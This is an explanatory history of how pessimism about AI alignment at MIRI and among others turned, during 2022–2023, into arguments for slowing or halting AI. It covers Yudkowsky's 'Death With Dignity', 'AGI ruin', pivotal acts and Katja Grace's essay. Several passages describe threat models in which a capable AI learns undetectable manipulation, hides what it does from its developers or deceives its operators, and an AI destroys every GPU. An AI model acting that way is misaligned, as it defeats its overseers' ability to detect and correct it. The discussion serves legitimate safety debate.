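# From pessimism about AI alignment to arguments for slowing AI, 2022–2023

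## What had alignment researchers lost hope in, and what does slowing AI mean?

AI alignment is the technical problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. A small research field formed around this problem after 2000, mostly among people who thought a misaligned AI of superhuman ability could cause human extinction. In 2022, several influential members of the field said publicly that they no longer expected a solution in time. By the end of 2023, some of them and many people outside the field wanted companies and governments to slow or stop AI development.

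The step from pessimism about alignment to arguing for slowing AI was less obvious at the time than it may look now. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, reported that people who feared extinction from AI had historically dismissed or ignored the idea of actively slowing it, although advice not to speed it up was popular.

Technical pessimism is the belief that researchers will probably not solve alignment before someone builds AI systems able to cause a catastrophe. Coordination pessimism is the belief that nobody can get companies and governments to slow or stop AI development enough to help. People in the field often state their overall outlook as a p(doom), their personal probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. A high p(doom) can come from either belief or both, so a reader can infer little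 from the number alone about what someone thinks should be done.

### Why a first failure could be final

The worry is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with something like the broad ability that lets human brains do astrophysics even though evolution never selected for it. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* starts from the premise that AGI able to do science would far outperform people as soon as anyone could build it, or very soon after. If so, developers may have little time to work with this dangerous kind of system while it is still weak enough to correct.

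Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of this view, explained the next step in a September 2021 group chat, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, published in November. Developers train a modern AI system by having people or programs score its outputs. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts the system's internal numbers to make better-scoring outputs more likely. Developers who train a weak system not to manipulate people can penalise only the manipulation they recognise. Yudkowsky expected this correction to be a narrow fix that would fail as the system became more capable. He argued that if developers trained a young AGI to answer that 2+2=5 in a few special contexts and then scaled it up, its general competence at arithmetic would probably override the special rule. In the same way, a much stronger system's general skill at finding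 plans that work would lead it back to manipulation, this time of a kind people cannot detect. The developers would be unable to learn from that failure and retrain the system, because the failure would kill them.

One anonymous participant in the chat found this unlikely. The participant argued that a useful system would need deep corrections from the start, and that a tendency to subvert its designers' goals was the kind of fault they would catch early. Yudkowsky replied that hiding what it is doing is also a useful strategy for a very intelligent system. Much of the disagreement about the difficulty of alignment is over whether good behaviour in weak systems is evidence about strong ones.

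### MIRI's record up to 2021

MIRI is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky abandoned that assumption, and by about 2003 the organisation had turned to alignment. It then spent years on community-building and public events. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it dropped its old name, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, after its 2012 conference, and from 2013 shifted effort from public outreach to mathematical research.

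Low expectations of everyone else were part of the reason. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is the transcript of an October 2013 meeting between MIRI and three critics of its plans. Yudkowsky told them that civilisation was not handling the problem and that he did not expect this to change, "so our mission: just go do it". He had never had much hope of approaching an AGI project on the brink of disaster and handing it results that would make its system safe. He thought the project would have to build for safety from the start. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the critics, thought more technical research would allow developers to add safety later in the process.

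In 2017 MIRI's senior staff concluded that AGI might arrive sooner than they had assumed. One reason was AlphaGo, a Go program that went from losing against weak professionals to dominating the best ones within months, without any large conceptual advance. MIRI announced in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) that it would keep a set of exploratory research directions private at least through that year. It feared that its results might bring AGI slightly closer and so leave less time for alignment. MIRI was already trying to preserve that time, though only by holding back its own work.

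The new research sought foundations for AI that did not rely on gradient descent and that people could make safe. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the domain or a flaw in the theory. Slow progress was part of the trouble, since the field "is working under a deadline", he wrote, and researchers do better to give up on work that goes too slowly and try something else.

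Lack of money does not explain the failure. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, including some on moving staff during the pandemic, up from roughly $1.9 million in 2017. Its donors had been generous enough that it held no formal fundraiser that winter. In the statement, MIRI did not write off alignment as a whole, and some staff were still trying to rescue the 2017 research. But its leaders were no more hopeful about what others were doing, and remained "quite pessimistic" about most of the proposals they had seen.

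Yudkowsky had no replacement plan by the time of the group chat that MIRI published in November 2021. When a participant asked how he would redeploy the field's researchers if he could dictate it, he answered that he did not know, that he considered the situation "incredibly grim", and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. He saw nothing left to do but prepare for a "miracle", some development that would violate his model of the situation. He thought that almost everyone in the field, except a few people he named, was avoiding the hard problems, and that more money would mostly produce more low-quality work.

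The same participants asked Yudkowsky whether the difficulty was technical or social. He said it was technical, because a handful of cooperating projects, or even a handful of major governments unwilling to start nuclear wars over the matter, could not stop somebody else from building a lethal AGI three months or two years later. When a participant objected that this sounded like a failure of humanity to coordinate, Yudkowsky answered, "Relative to remotely plausible levels of future coordination, we have a technical problem." His technical pessimism therefore included pessimism about coordination, since he called the problem technical only after ruling out a political solution. Anyone who came to expect more of governments could see a political problem in the same facts. In a preface to the transcript, he passed on a warning from the researcher Andrew Critch that pessimism about coordination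 can be self-fulfilling, because people who think coordination is impossible will not try it.

### The pivotal act

MIRI did not imagine that aligned AI would spread from company to company until all AI was safe. It expected that whoever first had an aligned AGI would need to use it to remove the danger from everyone else's. MIRI (2017) set out the reasoning in a fundraising appeal, working backwards from a good outcome:

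1. To choose its long-run future well, humanity needs a stable period without severe time pressure.
2. Before that, someone has to end the "acute risk period", the years in which AGI might cause an existential catastrophe.
3. Ending it takes some powerful new technology, and the likeliest way to get one soon enough is to have AGI develop it.
4. That AGI should be a "minimal aligned AGI", with only the capabilities that this task requires, because every further capability makes alignment harder.
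5. Building it takes a careful and secretive project with a long lead over its rivals, whose developers can account for all the AGI-grade computation in their system.

MIRI did not believe that any such project existed, and it was not planning to build the AGI itself. It hoped to contribute at the start of the process by helping the field find designs that are easier to understand and align.

MIRI calls the decisive use of such a system a pivotal act, meaning one action that prevents anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, defines the term more broadly as any action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. It adds that by late 2021 researchers used the term for events that secure a win or make one drastically more likely. Its examples include a limited AGI that prevents hostile superintelligences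 from arising, and one that copies human researchers into software and runs them fast enough to do decades or centuries of alignment research. Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that destroys every GPU, the type of chip on which most AI systems run. He has said that he does not advocate this and uses it only to indicate roughly how much power the task requires.

The Arbital entry also compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, red ones good and black ones disastrous. A card that permanently kept all aces from appearing would matter enormously, but one that made the dealing 1% slower would not count. The entry treats a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies as a borderline case. Someone who judges proposals by this test will tend to pass over measures that each delay AI by a year or so, however valuable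 those delays might be together. When MIRI turned to policy in 2023, it kept the goal of ending the acute risk period but now hoped to reach it through an international agreement to halt AI.

### What "alignment is hopeless" can mean

A person who calls alignment hopeless may mean that nobody can solve it in practice, however long they have. More often, they mean that researchers might solve it eventually, but not before someone builds a dangerous AGI. Sometimes they mean that an extra year or dollar spent on alignment now achieves less than it would elsewhere. Tractability is the usual word for how much progress one more unit of effort produces.

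Most of the texts claim that alignment will not be solved in time. Soares's deadline is an example, and so is Yudkowsky's forecast in the 2021 chat that alignment, at its present rate of progress, would be far behind when AGI arrived. *What would we do if alignment were futile*, a post on the Alignment Forum, assumed his view was right, stating that current research is nowhere close to a solution and that this is "unlikely to change by the time AGI is developed". Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI ruin*, listed 43 reasons for expecting AGI to be lethal, but said he was not claiming that alignment is impossible. He wrote that people would work out which ideas succeed if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. Extra time would meet only the first of these conditions, because it does not by itself allow retries.

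Claims that alignment is outright impossible are harder to find. Yudkowsky came close in the 2021 chat when he spoke of "waiting on a miracle for alignment to be possible at all", but he was talking about a builder who had two years to do the work.

The claim about effort often appears alongside the claim about time. Soares gave up the 2017 research because he thought other projects had a better chance, and Yudkowsky's remark about money was a judgement about tractability. But a researcher can accept one claim without the other. Someone who expects alignment to fail may still think it the best use of a career if every alternative looks worse, and someone who thinks its prospects are fair may think the next dollar is better spent elsewhere.

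### Slowing, pausing and halting

Slowing AI means any deliberate action that makes dangerous AI arrive later, from redirecting funds to a ban. Grace included three kinds:

- less AI progress overall, as would happen if general funding for AI declined;
- a shift of effort away from work that leads more directly to risky outcomes, for instance if widespread concern about very large models moved people and money to other projects;
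- a stop to whole categories of work until strong confidence in their safety is possible, which for some systems might mean for good.

This broad definition includes safety measures that slow progress only as a side effect, such as a requirement to show that a system is safe before building it. Grace acknowledged that parts of it already had supporters under other names. Researchers had discussed "differential progress", the shift of effort in her list, and had thought about coordinating to slow down later.

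The proposals of 2023 differ mainly in how they end. A pause stops some class of AI training for a short, fixed period. A halt has no end date and lasts until stated conditions hold. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel contrasted a "6 month moratorium" with a "forever moratorium until we solve alignment" in his interview *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Only a halt fits Grace's description of stopping work until it is safe. A pause ends on schedule whether or not anyone has learned how to make the next system safe, so its value depends on what people do during it.

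Delay may also have drawbacks. Critics warn, for example, of an overhang, which is unused computing power or know-how that builds up during a delay and could make later progress more abrupt.

Whether advocates of slowing AI get a hearing depends on the Overton window, the range of positions people can state publicly without being dismissed. The window may move because people encounter good arguments or alarming events. It may also move through an availability cascade, in which each public statement of a belief makes it seem more plausible and riskier to dispute, so the belief spreads further.

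### Main documents, April 2022 to January 2024

- April 2022: Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" post on the web forum LessWrong.
- 5 June 2022: *AGI ruin*, by Yudkowsky, also on LessWrong.
- 22 December 2022: the essay on slowing down AI by Grace.
- March 2023: the open letter for a six-month pause, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks.
- March 2023: Yudkowsky's article in TIME magazine.
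- May 2023: a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among its signatories.
- January 2024: MIRI's account of its new strategy, by its chief executive, Malo Bourgon.

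## Why did the bleakest texts of spring 2022 reject slowing AI?

In "Death With Dignity", posted on LessWrong on 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would not solve alignment and would not even try very hard. He did not ask for more time, although this belief gave him an obvious reason to want it. He thought that if one company held back, the next would cause the catastrophe instead. Most of the post is about how people should keep working when they expect to fail.

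### What Yudkowsky expected to happen

Yudkowsky began by saying that MIRI had not solved alignment but at least knew that it had not. He gave the proposals of Paul Christiano, another leading alignment researcher, no chance of working in real life. He thought Chris Olah's research on what happens inside neural networks might at best let someone at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, warn that a new system was perhaps planning to deceive its operators.

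He then imagined how the laboratory would respond. Management asks what to do about the warning, but nobody knows how to build a system without the fault. Management carries on because the evidence is uncertain and other projects are close behind, and the warning signal soon disappears.

The argument is only partly technical. A company that had no close rivals, or had an agreement with them, could respond to an uncertain warning by switching the system off. Later in the post, Yudkowsky ruled this out. He wrote that the difficulty was not mainly a social or political one of getting people to listen. He predicted that if DeepMind and Anthropic both understood the danger and stopped, Facebook AI Research, Meta's laboratory, would destroy the world about a year later, though he marked the figure as a guess by putting a question mark after "year".

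### The log-odds rule

In place of hope, Yudkowsky proposed that people try to raise humanity's log odds of survival. If the probability of survival is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. With base-2 logarithms, each doubling of the odds adds one bit.

If a project raises humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 2%, the odds go from 1/99 to 2/98 and the log odds from about −6.63 to −5.61. That is a gain of about one bit, which Yudkowsky called a dignity point. Starting from 50%, one extra percentage point would add only 0.06 bits, and gaining a whole bit would require raising the chance to about 67%. Doubling a chance of 0.1% also adds about a bit, although the result still rounds to zero, which is what Yudkowsky meant by doubling humanity's chances "from 0% to 0%".

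The purpose of the rule was largely psychological. *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* explains that people who see no decent chance of success often do nothing, even when one action is still better than the others. They could try to change their own psychology, but that is hard. They could persuade themselves that success is likely, but such a large false belief would distort their other judgements. Yudkowsky wanted them to change the goal instead, to one they could make progress on.

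The rule does not favour alignment research over politics. Log odds go up whenever the probability goes up, so a treaty that raised the chance of survival from 1% to 2% would add the same bit as a theorem that did so. Yudkowsky accepted this, and included a huge effort at coordination in his picture of a dignified death. He also wrote that humanity would die with more dignity if DeepMind and Anthropic backed off and left Facebook to cause the disaster. Slowing AI therefore had some value on his own scale, but he rejected it as a way to survive.

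Yudkowsky also warned readers against planning as if an unlikely scheme will succeed just because everyone dies if it fails. People who do this rarely stop at one assumption, and three independent assumptions, each with a one in ten chance of being true, are all true in only one possible world in a thousand. He thought alignment was so treacherous that a scheme that looks 40% likely to work at first sight has no chance in practice, and that desperate schemes usually do harm. He advised people to plan for the world they actually expected and be ready to use any unexpected good news. His warning applies equally to clever technical ideas and to political campaigns that assume governments will cooperate.

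### How much of it was a joke

The date of the post confused many readers, and Yudkowsky added to the confusion. In the questions and answers at the end, an imaginary reader asks whether it is all an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers that of course it is, then hints heavily that it is not.

A colleague at MIRI later posted a clarification, which Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed. According to it, the title was a joke because it announced a MIRI "strategy", and a high estimate of doom is not a strategy. The answer to the last question was also a joke. In the rest of the post, Yudkowsky stated his views honestly in his usual colloquial style, though he did not mean "0%" literally. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and it did not require its staff to think in terms of dignity.

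Not everyone at MIRI shared Yudkowsky's estimate. The colleague had surveyed the research staff about a year earlier, and the five who replied put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. These five may not represent the whole staff, but three of them gave humanity about one chance in three.

The colleague also described how Soares's estimate had changed. In 2014 Soares reportedly gave only a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. After a conference in Puerto Rico he put humanity's chance of success above 10%, because he was impressed by its cooperative spirit and some of the key people seemed to understand the problem. He lowered his estimate again when the political situation worsened and when he decided that those people understood less than he had thought. Soares's overall forecast therefore depended partly on what he expected of other people.

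Another forum user objected that MIRI had written off most approaches without telling anybody what to do instead, and that some people felt abandoned. The colleague replied with a list of recommendations:

- think more clearly, and help people in machine learning and the sciences to understand the situation;
- work out why alignment researchers disagree;
- attempt alignment itself, especially by new methods;
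- consider what good surprises are possible, and build teams able to exploit them.

The list did not include slowing AI. The colleague still thought a crucial good surprise was most likely to come from alignment research, but acknowledged that Yudkowsky might disagree.

### Why restraint would only move the deadline

Yudkowsky explained the reasoning behind his one-year guess in *AGI ruin* that June. His fourth point was that people cannot simply decide not to build AGI. GPUs are everywhere, and researchers keep improving algorithms and publishing the results, so groups with less and less of the world's computing power become able to build a lethal system. He estimated that five other groups would reach this ability within two years of the leader. If the strongest developers all refrain, the deadline is only delayed until a weaker one catches up.

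He wrote that the deadline would go away only if progress in both computer hardware and software stopped completely across the whole Earth. In March 2023 he would ask governments for something close to this, but in June 2022 he did not discuss how anyone might bring it about. He remarked instead that people who openly disdained all talk of AGI safety were running some of the large laboratories, including Facebook's.

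Even unlimited time would not have satisfied him, because researchers would still have had only one critical attempt. He wrote that this limit alone would be a terrible threat by historical standards.

The argument shows that voluntary restraint by a few companies would be temporary, but not that the time gained would be worthless. That depends on how much alignment research could achieve in that time, a point Grace took up in December. Yudkowsky passed over it because he was looking for a pivotal act, and a year's delay by DeepMind would not be one. He dismissed building only weak, safe systems for the same reason, as they would do nothing to stop a competitor six months later.

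Other alignment researchers were less sure that cooperation would fail. In August 2022, *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* collected eight team members' views on each of Yudkowsky's points. His claim that the world cannot cooperate to avoid AGI was among the most divisive. Three comments rated it "unclear", and a fourth mostly disagreed. One member thought worldwide cooperation would be very difficult, but that cooperation between Western laboratories looked feasible and might gain time or even end the acute risk period. Another thought extreme things can happen in global politics when circumstances are extreme enough.

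The team also objected to framing the problem around a pivotal act. They agreed that somebody must end the period of acute risk, but did not assume that a small group would do it with a single move. One member expected most of the world to oppose building a tremendously ambitious AGI and to prefer many limited systems. The task would then be to help this majority restrain the few who disagreed. The team listed possible lines of work, including controls on computing power, publication norms, and public demonstrations of misaligned AI.

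The eight DeepMind employees were a small and unusual sample, and they did not speak for the company. Some of them also judged one-sentence summaries, and the summary of this point was only that the world can't just decide not to build AGI. Someone could agree with that and still think cooperation worth attempting. But they were specialists who had read Yudkowsky's list and took much of it seriously, and they did not find his dismissal of politics obvious.

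### The gain-of-function test

In discussions that spring, people sceptical of AI policy often pointed to gain-of-function research in biology, which includes experiments that make a virus more infectious or deadly in order to study it. Critics fear that such a virus could escape from a laboratory and start a pandemic. When someone argued that a ban on AGI was hard but possible, a sceptic challenged them to win a ban on gain-of-function research first, then move on to the much harder problem of AGI. The sceptic argued that success would bring valuable experience, while failure would cure "foolish optimists" of their optimism sooner.

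The history of gain-of-function research gave the sceptics some support. The United States introduced a moratorium on it in 2014 and lifted it in December 2017, as Econlib recounts. One participant pointed out that the moratorium had covered only federal funding, and that even this had been controversial. No ban followed the Covid-19 pandemic, although a laboratory leak was at least a plausible origin. The participant blamed lopsided incentives, since the researchers have their careers at stake while the issue is minor for most of the public. AI companies would have far more money to defend, and their products would keep bringing benefits until something went wrong.

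Gain-of-function research may not be the easier case. An American policy adviser who wanted to restrict it would have to deal with the National Institutes of Health, which has overseen the field for decades and, according to one defender of AI policy, does not like listening to outsiders. AI had no comparable agency. Officials were asking what to do, and the experts either had no answer or disagreed. Governments have also had some success in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, which another participant thought was probably harder than banning gain-of-function experiments. If that is right, governments can fail to ban those experiments and still succeed at something harder.

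In the same discussion, a sceptic asked exactly what a law banning AGI would say. The sceptic argued that if officials had to approve every program before anyone ran it, the whole technology industry would fight the rule, and the government would struggle to find staff who could tell dangerous code from harmless. A law against AI that kills people would add little to existing laws against killing, because the fear was of a developer who sincerely thinks a system is safe. The sceptic was more hopeful about requiring government permission to use more than a set amount of computing power. Both sides agreed that this would work only if AGI was expensive. The defender imagined fewer than 20 Western firms with projects costing over $1 billion each, and conceded that policy would probably not help much if as many organisations could build AGI as can run a hedge fund.

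The more serious problem with the test is the time it would take. Rafael Harth (2022) wrote in *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)* that the test made sense only to people who had already decided that policy was a dead end and wanted to waste no effort on it. If policy might work, there was probably not enough time to win the easier fight first, especially if the person who raised the idea had to win it without the community's help. Harth compared the test to forbidding alignment researchers to work on the hard problem until they had solved all the easier ones.

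A defender of the test replied that alignment researchers more or less do work that way. MIRI had studied simplified mathematical problems that contained part of the real difficulty, such as how an AI could trust a successor it had built. Similarly, a global ban on gain-of-function research would face many of the same obstacles as a global ban on AGI. The counterargument was that MIRI had published its work on this problem in 2013, and the rest of the field had not waited for it to succeed before starting other work. If a campaign against gain-of-function research took eight years to succeed and everyone only then agreed to try AI policy, it might be too late. The lack of a ban so far also didn't prove much, because the alignment community had put so little effort into getting one.

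*Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans* is more favorable to the idea, presenting it as training. Campaigners might learn what works, or at least what does not, and a mistake would do less harm than in AI. These benefits don't depend on finishing the gain-of-function campaign before anyone starts on AI.

Later events support the worry about time. The federal government released a new framework for gain-of-function research only in May 2024, according to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, and by early 2025 the second Trump administration was poised to impose a ban. People who accepted the challenge in April 2022 would have waited nearly three years for a result. They would also have learned little about their own ability to persuade, because the policy came with a change of president.

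### Three replies from people who took the pessimism seriously

The LessWrong user lc argued that anyone truly pessimistic about alignment should be trying to delay AGI, much as Israel tries to delay Iran's nuclear programme. Israel builds missile defences but does not rely on them. It also gets its allies to impose sanctions, sabotages facilities and tries to persuade nuclear scientists to defect. In lc's view, Israeli strategists would not be swayed by hearing that Iran will get the bomb eventually, because that may never happen, or not in the lifetime of people now living, and each day without an Iranian bomb is a gain in itself. Likewise, lc argued, the less hope people have for alignment, the more of their time they should spend finding ways to slow AGI. The user was surprised to find so little interest in this, and readers disputed whether the subject was taboo.

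The proposed organisation would talk to researchers at the leading laboratories, test which approaches persuaded them, and help them find other work. As a trial, lc had joined the online chat of EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that built and openly released large language models, and spent about an hour politely arguing that its work was speeding up a catastrophe. Some members admitted to a perhaps unhealthy interest in publishing impressive results. Soon afterwards the group began using its models for alignment research, as it had said it would, though lc did not claim to know whether the conversation had helped. EleutherAI was also an easy audience, since many members already shared the concern, and one reader warned that most capabilities researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI did not.

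Readers raised two other objections. One was that accusing researchers of hastening the apocalypse might turn them against better arguments later. The other was that the researchers who agreed to leave would be those who cared most about safety, so the work would pass to people who cared less. lc answered that a researcher's concern for alignment does little good if their daily work brings AGI closer. One reader had long opposed calls for a ban because the AI industry employed most of the experts whose support any policy would need, but had since changed sides, partly because their median date for AGI had moved from around 2040 to around 2030.

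lc accepted a good deal of Yudkowsky's argument about the spread of technology. If everyone knew how to build AGI for somewhere between one and ten billion dollars, lc wrote, delaying tactics would probably fail. The user disagreed about where things stood in 2022. The big advances of the previous decade seemed to have come from the research and spending of a few top laboratories more than from better chips, so persuading those laboratories to stop, or to publish less, could hold back everyone else. For Yudkowsky the knowledge was already escaping.

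Harth cared more about how MIRI was dividing the field's attention than about any particular plan. He listed four approaches with a small chance of preventing disaster: moving a large part of the field from capabilities to safety, solving alignment, finding a simple specification of human values, and getting countries to agree to build many narrow AI systems instead of a general one. He then imagined somebody who is more than 99% sure that the approach they know best will fail, but who recommends that everyone continue with it and ignore the rest. Harth said it was not obvious how this person differed from Yudkowsky, though he did not say that the description fit him. He argued that if alignment's chance of success is low enough, the alternatives deserve a look, and he asked how low it would have to be.

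A single figure can't settle the choice, because it also depends on how bad the alternatives are. Harth supposed that Yudkowsky thought the other approaches even more hopeless, but asked how anyone could be confident of that when so few people had tried them. He wondered whether anyone was 99% sure, or 99.99% sure, that human values have no simple specification and that the policy problem has no solution. MIRI might be right to stay with alignment because it was good at it, but it could have advised others to work on something else. One reader believed that MIRI had considered a ban on AI research and judged it practically impossible, given that nobody could ban even gain-of-function research. Harth wanted MIRI to publish the details. Another reader suggested that MIRI hadn't done so because anyone able to solve the problem would need to spot such flaws alone.

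Jeffrey Ladish objected mainly to the mood of Yudkowsky's post. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), he borrowed an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly can try to limit the damage, but usually loses anyway. It is better to identify the cards that could still win the game, called outs, and play as if one will turn up. Ladish thought this was Yudkowsky's strategy under a name that would not make people think of terminally ill patients. A leading alignment researcher had just told him that Yudkowsky's constant criticism of everyone's plans had hurt their motivation.

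Thinking in terms of "outs" made slowing AI an option again. Ladish's possible outs included governance strategies that would give researchers more time and weaken the race between developers. He also expected any successful plan to need several things to go right, and thought it reasonable to work on one of them even if the others looked unlikely. On that view, extra time does not have to save the world alone, as a pivotal act would.

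Critics replied that a Magic player knows which cards are in the deck, while nobody knows all the ways AI might turn out well. Someone who treats buying time as the only out might adopt a reckless plan to get it and ruin better chances they had not noticed. A hundred people each playing to a different out might also get in one another's way. Ladish admitted that he did not know of any outs himself. He worried more that people would stop looking for good plans than that they would invent dangerous ones.

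### Why pessimism about both leaves no case for delay

People equally pessimistic about alignment could disagree about slowing AI because they gave politics different odds of success. Suppose, for illustration, that alignment has a 1% chance of success on the present schedule and a 21% chance with ten more years. A certain amount of effort adds 0.1 percentage points if it goes into alignment research. The same effort put into politics adds 20 points multiplied by its chance of winning the ten years. If that chance is 1 in 20, politics adds 1 point, ten times as much as research. If it is 1 in 10,000, politics adds 0.002 points, and research adds fifty times as much.

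In the spring of 2022, Yudkowsky thought that a few companies might conceivably hold back, but that this would gain only a year or so and would not save anyone. A worldwide halt might gain enough time, but he did not expect one. Anyone who agreed with him on both points had no reason to campaign for delay, even if they were sure that alignment would fail.

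## What did Katja Grace's essay of December 2022 argue?

On 22 December 2022, Grace published a long answer to the reasons people had given her for not trying to slow AI. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had collected several of these reasons that August in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*. In November, a post on LessWrong had urged more people to work on buying time, which means delaying dangerous AI so that others have longer to make it safe. Most people around Grace still quickly dismissed the idea of slowing AI, which she thought was a mistake.

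### Alexander's three objections

Alexander opened his piece, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) released on 9 August, by imagining a world where oil companies and environmental campaigners belonged to a single "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. He wrote that AI was like that because two of the biggest safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest companies making AI more capable. Yet many people in AI safety believed that unaligned AI could end the world, that nobody knew how to align it, and that delay was the best chance. Perhaps, he suggested, they should treat AI companies the way environmentalists treat oil companies. He ruled out anything violent or illegal, but said they could be less impressed by friends who took jobs at AI companies and could push for regulation. He thought even clumsy rules might work, since such rules had effectively stopped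 genetically modified crops in Europe and nuclear power in the United States.

He also gave reasons to dislike the idea, which Grace summarised roughly as follows:

- Campaigners would mostly slow down the United States and the most careful companies. Other countries and more reckless companies would then get to AGI first, and everything would depend on their competence and their values.
- Avoiding such a race would take coordination with the whole world, including some large and frightening countries that are hard to talk to.
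- The people who make AI more capable are friends of the AI safety community. A campaign against their work would betray them, and would cost the community the goodwill it needs if companies are to take safety seriously.

Alexander did not think these objections settled the matter. In September 2022 he described *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* as an overview of different opinions, and in March 2023 he asked people to stop citing him as an authority against slowing AI, which he did not oppose. He had written the post because every few weeks somebody published an essay asking why nobody was slowing AI, and everyone agreed with it, but it contained no specifics and nothing happened.

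This does not quite match Grace's experience, in which people usually answered "of course not". Both accounts could be accurate if people liked the general suggestion but lost interest when asked who should do what. Grace also acknowledged that she saw only a small part of a large community.

### Different standards of ambition

Grace began with an imaginary conversation. Some people fear that AI will kill everyone and propose designing a godlike AI of perfect goodness to prevent it. They admit that this is ambitious, but say that it is important and that they are very clever. After a decade and a half they give up. Somebody then suggests trying to stop the dangerous AI from being built, and they reply that they aren't delusional enough to think they could coordinate so many people.

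The conversation is a caricature, but it is close to MIRI's history. Grace objected that alignment researchers responded to enormous technical obstacles with enormous efforts, but treated obstacles to slowing AI as a reason to stop thinking about it. If Yudkowsky had brought the same attitude to alignment in 2005, she wrote, he would have noticed the obstacles and given up. She did not find it at all obvious that slowing AI was much harder than designing a safe machine able to take over the world before anyone else built an unsafe one.

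A person can accept this argument and still prefer technical work. A small group can attempt a theory of alignment without anyone's permission, whereas a campaign to slow AI succeeds only if other people change what they do. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, said that his own resources were limited and that he thought it better to use them to get developers to adopt good alignment techniques. Another reader complained that Grace's "we" was misleading, because the people on LessWrong were not the ones building the godlike AI, and said that if they started an AI company, it would come fifth. The consistency argument counts only against people who have not compared the two kinds of work.

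Grace suspected that less respectable motives were also involved. Some people hoped to live to see the benefits of advanced AI, and a delay might mean dying just before they arrived. Others disliked looking like Luddites, or found the creation of minds too interesting to oppose. Advocating delay also meant obstructing somebody else's project, which feels more aggressive than working on one's own. She also noticed a habit of dismissing limited effects. People counted a delay as no delay if it could not last forever, and a regulation as worthless if it would miss some dangerous projects. She tentatively suggested that the search for a pivotal act encouraged this habit, but said this might be unfair.

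Grace's essay, which later reviewers on LessWrong thought very influential, reached a modest conclusion. She said she could go either way on whether any attempt to slow AI in the near term was a good idea. Her tentative guess was yes, but her main point was that people should think about it. In a shorter version on Twitter, which peterhartree (2022) shared on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Katja Grace*, she said that people had "like eighteen reasons" to dismiss the idea out of hand, and that she disputed them.

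### How pessimistic Grace was

Grace was less pessimistic about alignment than Yudkowsky. She wrote that the median machine-learning researcher in a recent survey gave AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity, and that about half of the respondents were more pessimistic than she was. This would put her estimate near the median.

She sounded similarly moderate in *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, a Hear This Idea interview from after the pause letter of March 2023. She took the idea of slowing AI seriously without treating alignment as hopeless. AI Impacts was a project at MIRI, though she called it "pretty separate". Asked about the claim that a superhuman AI would have bad goals, she said this was where she felt most hopeful. Systems that learn from many examples are good at picking up details nobody could write down, such as what a human face looks like, and she thought they might learn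 human values the same way. She was still asking herself whether slowing AI was a good idea, and whether it should mean delaying the start of training or the release of finished systems.

The survey figure needs some caution. Grace, who had run a survey of researchers herself, recalled writing to about a thousand in Asia and hearing back from perhaps a hundred. If so few replied, those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. A median also doesn't show consensus, since half the respondents gave that figure or a lower one. One critic added that the same respondents thought great benefits from AI much more likely than disaster, so their answers don't show that they wanted it to slow down.

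### Technologies people have held back

Grace argued against what she thought was a common assumption, that technology follows a fixed path and that trying to block any part of it is futile and extreme. Her first argument was that nobody has a reason to build a machine that is worse than useless to its owner. If an unaligned superintelligence would probably kill the people who switched it on, they have no strong economic incentive to build it. They might still build one by mistake, or because they cared more about a scientific triumph than about distant risks.

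People also hold back valuable technologies. Grace's examples, which she offered as guesses, included nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food and geoengineering. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Early researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, organised a moratorium on their own work and then adopted guidelines that prohibited certain experiments. Countries barely pursue human cloning or the genetic alteration of babies, even though they have no explicit agreement against it and might gain a competitive advantage. A scientist in China who used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to produce such babies went to prison.

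Economic incentives can be weak even when nobody is trying to slow a technology down. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, when bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans a year. No one seriously tried to turn the mould into a drug until 1939.

These cases show that slowing a valuable technology is fairly ordinary. They are weaker evidence that anyone can stop one everywhere, which is what Yudkowsky thought survival required. Readers of the essay pointed out that governments had held back nuclear power far more than nuclear weapons. If AI went the same way, the public would lose many of its benefits while armies kept developing the most dangerous systems. Another reader argued that governments could restrict genetically modified crops at little immediate cost because the crops were new, whereas whole economies already relied on fossil fuels. On that reasoning,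 AI would become harder to slow as more businesses came to depend on it.

The United States had recently restricted exports of AI chips to China, and one reader thought this should end the comparison with gain-of-function research, where no government had acted on that scale. But the US was trying to hold back a rival, which is weak evidence that it would hold back its own companies.

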